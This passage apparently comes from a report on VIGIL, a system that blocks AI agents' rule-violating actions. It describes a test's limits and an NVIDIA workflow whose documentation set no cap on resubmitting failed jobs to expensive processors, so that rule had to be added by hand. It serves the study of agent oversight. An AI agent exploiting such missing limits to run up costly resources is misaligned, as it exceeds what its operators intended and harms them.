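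This test used harmless stand-ins for external commands, and it did not measure how many violations VIGIL missed or whether agents could finish their tasks after a block. The test also showed that documentation can be incomplete. One NVIDIA workflow set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive processors, a problem NVIDIA acknowledged. Someone had to supply that rule separately because VIGIL could not have taken it from the workflow's documentation.
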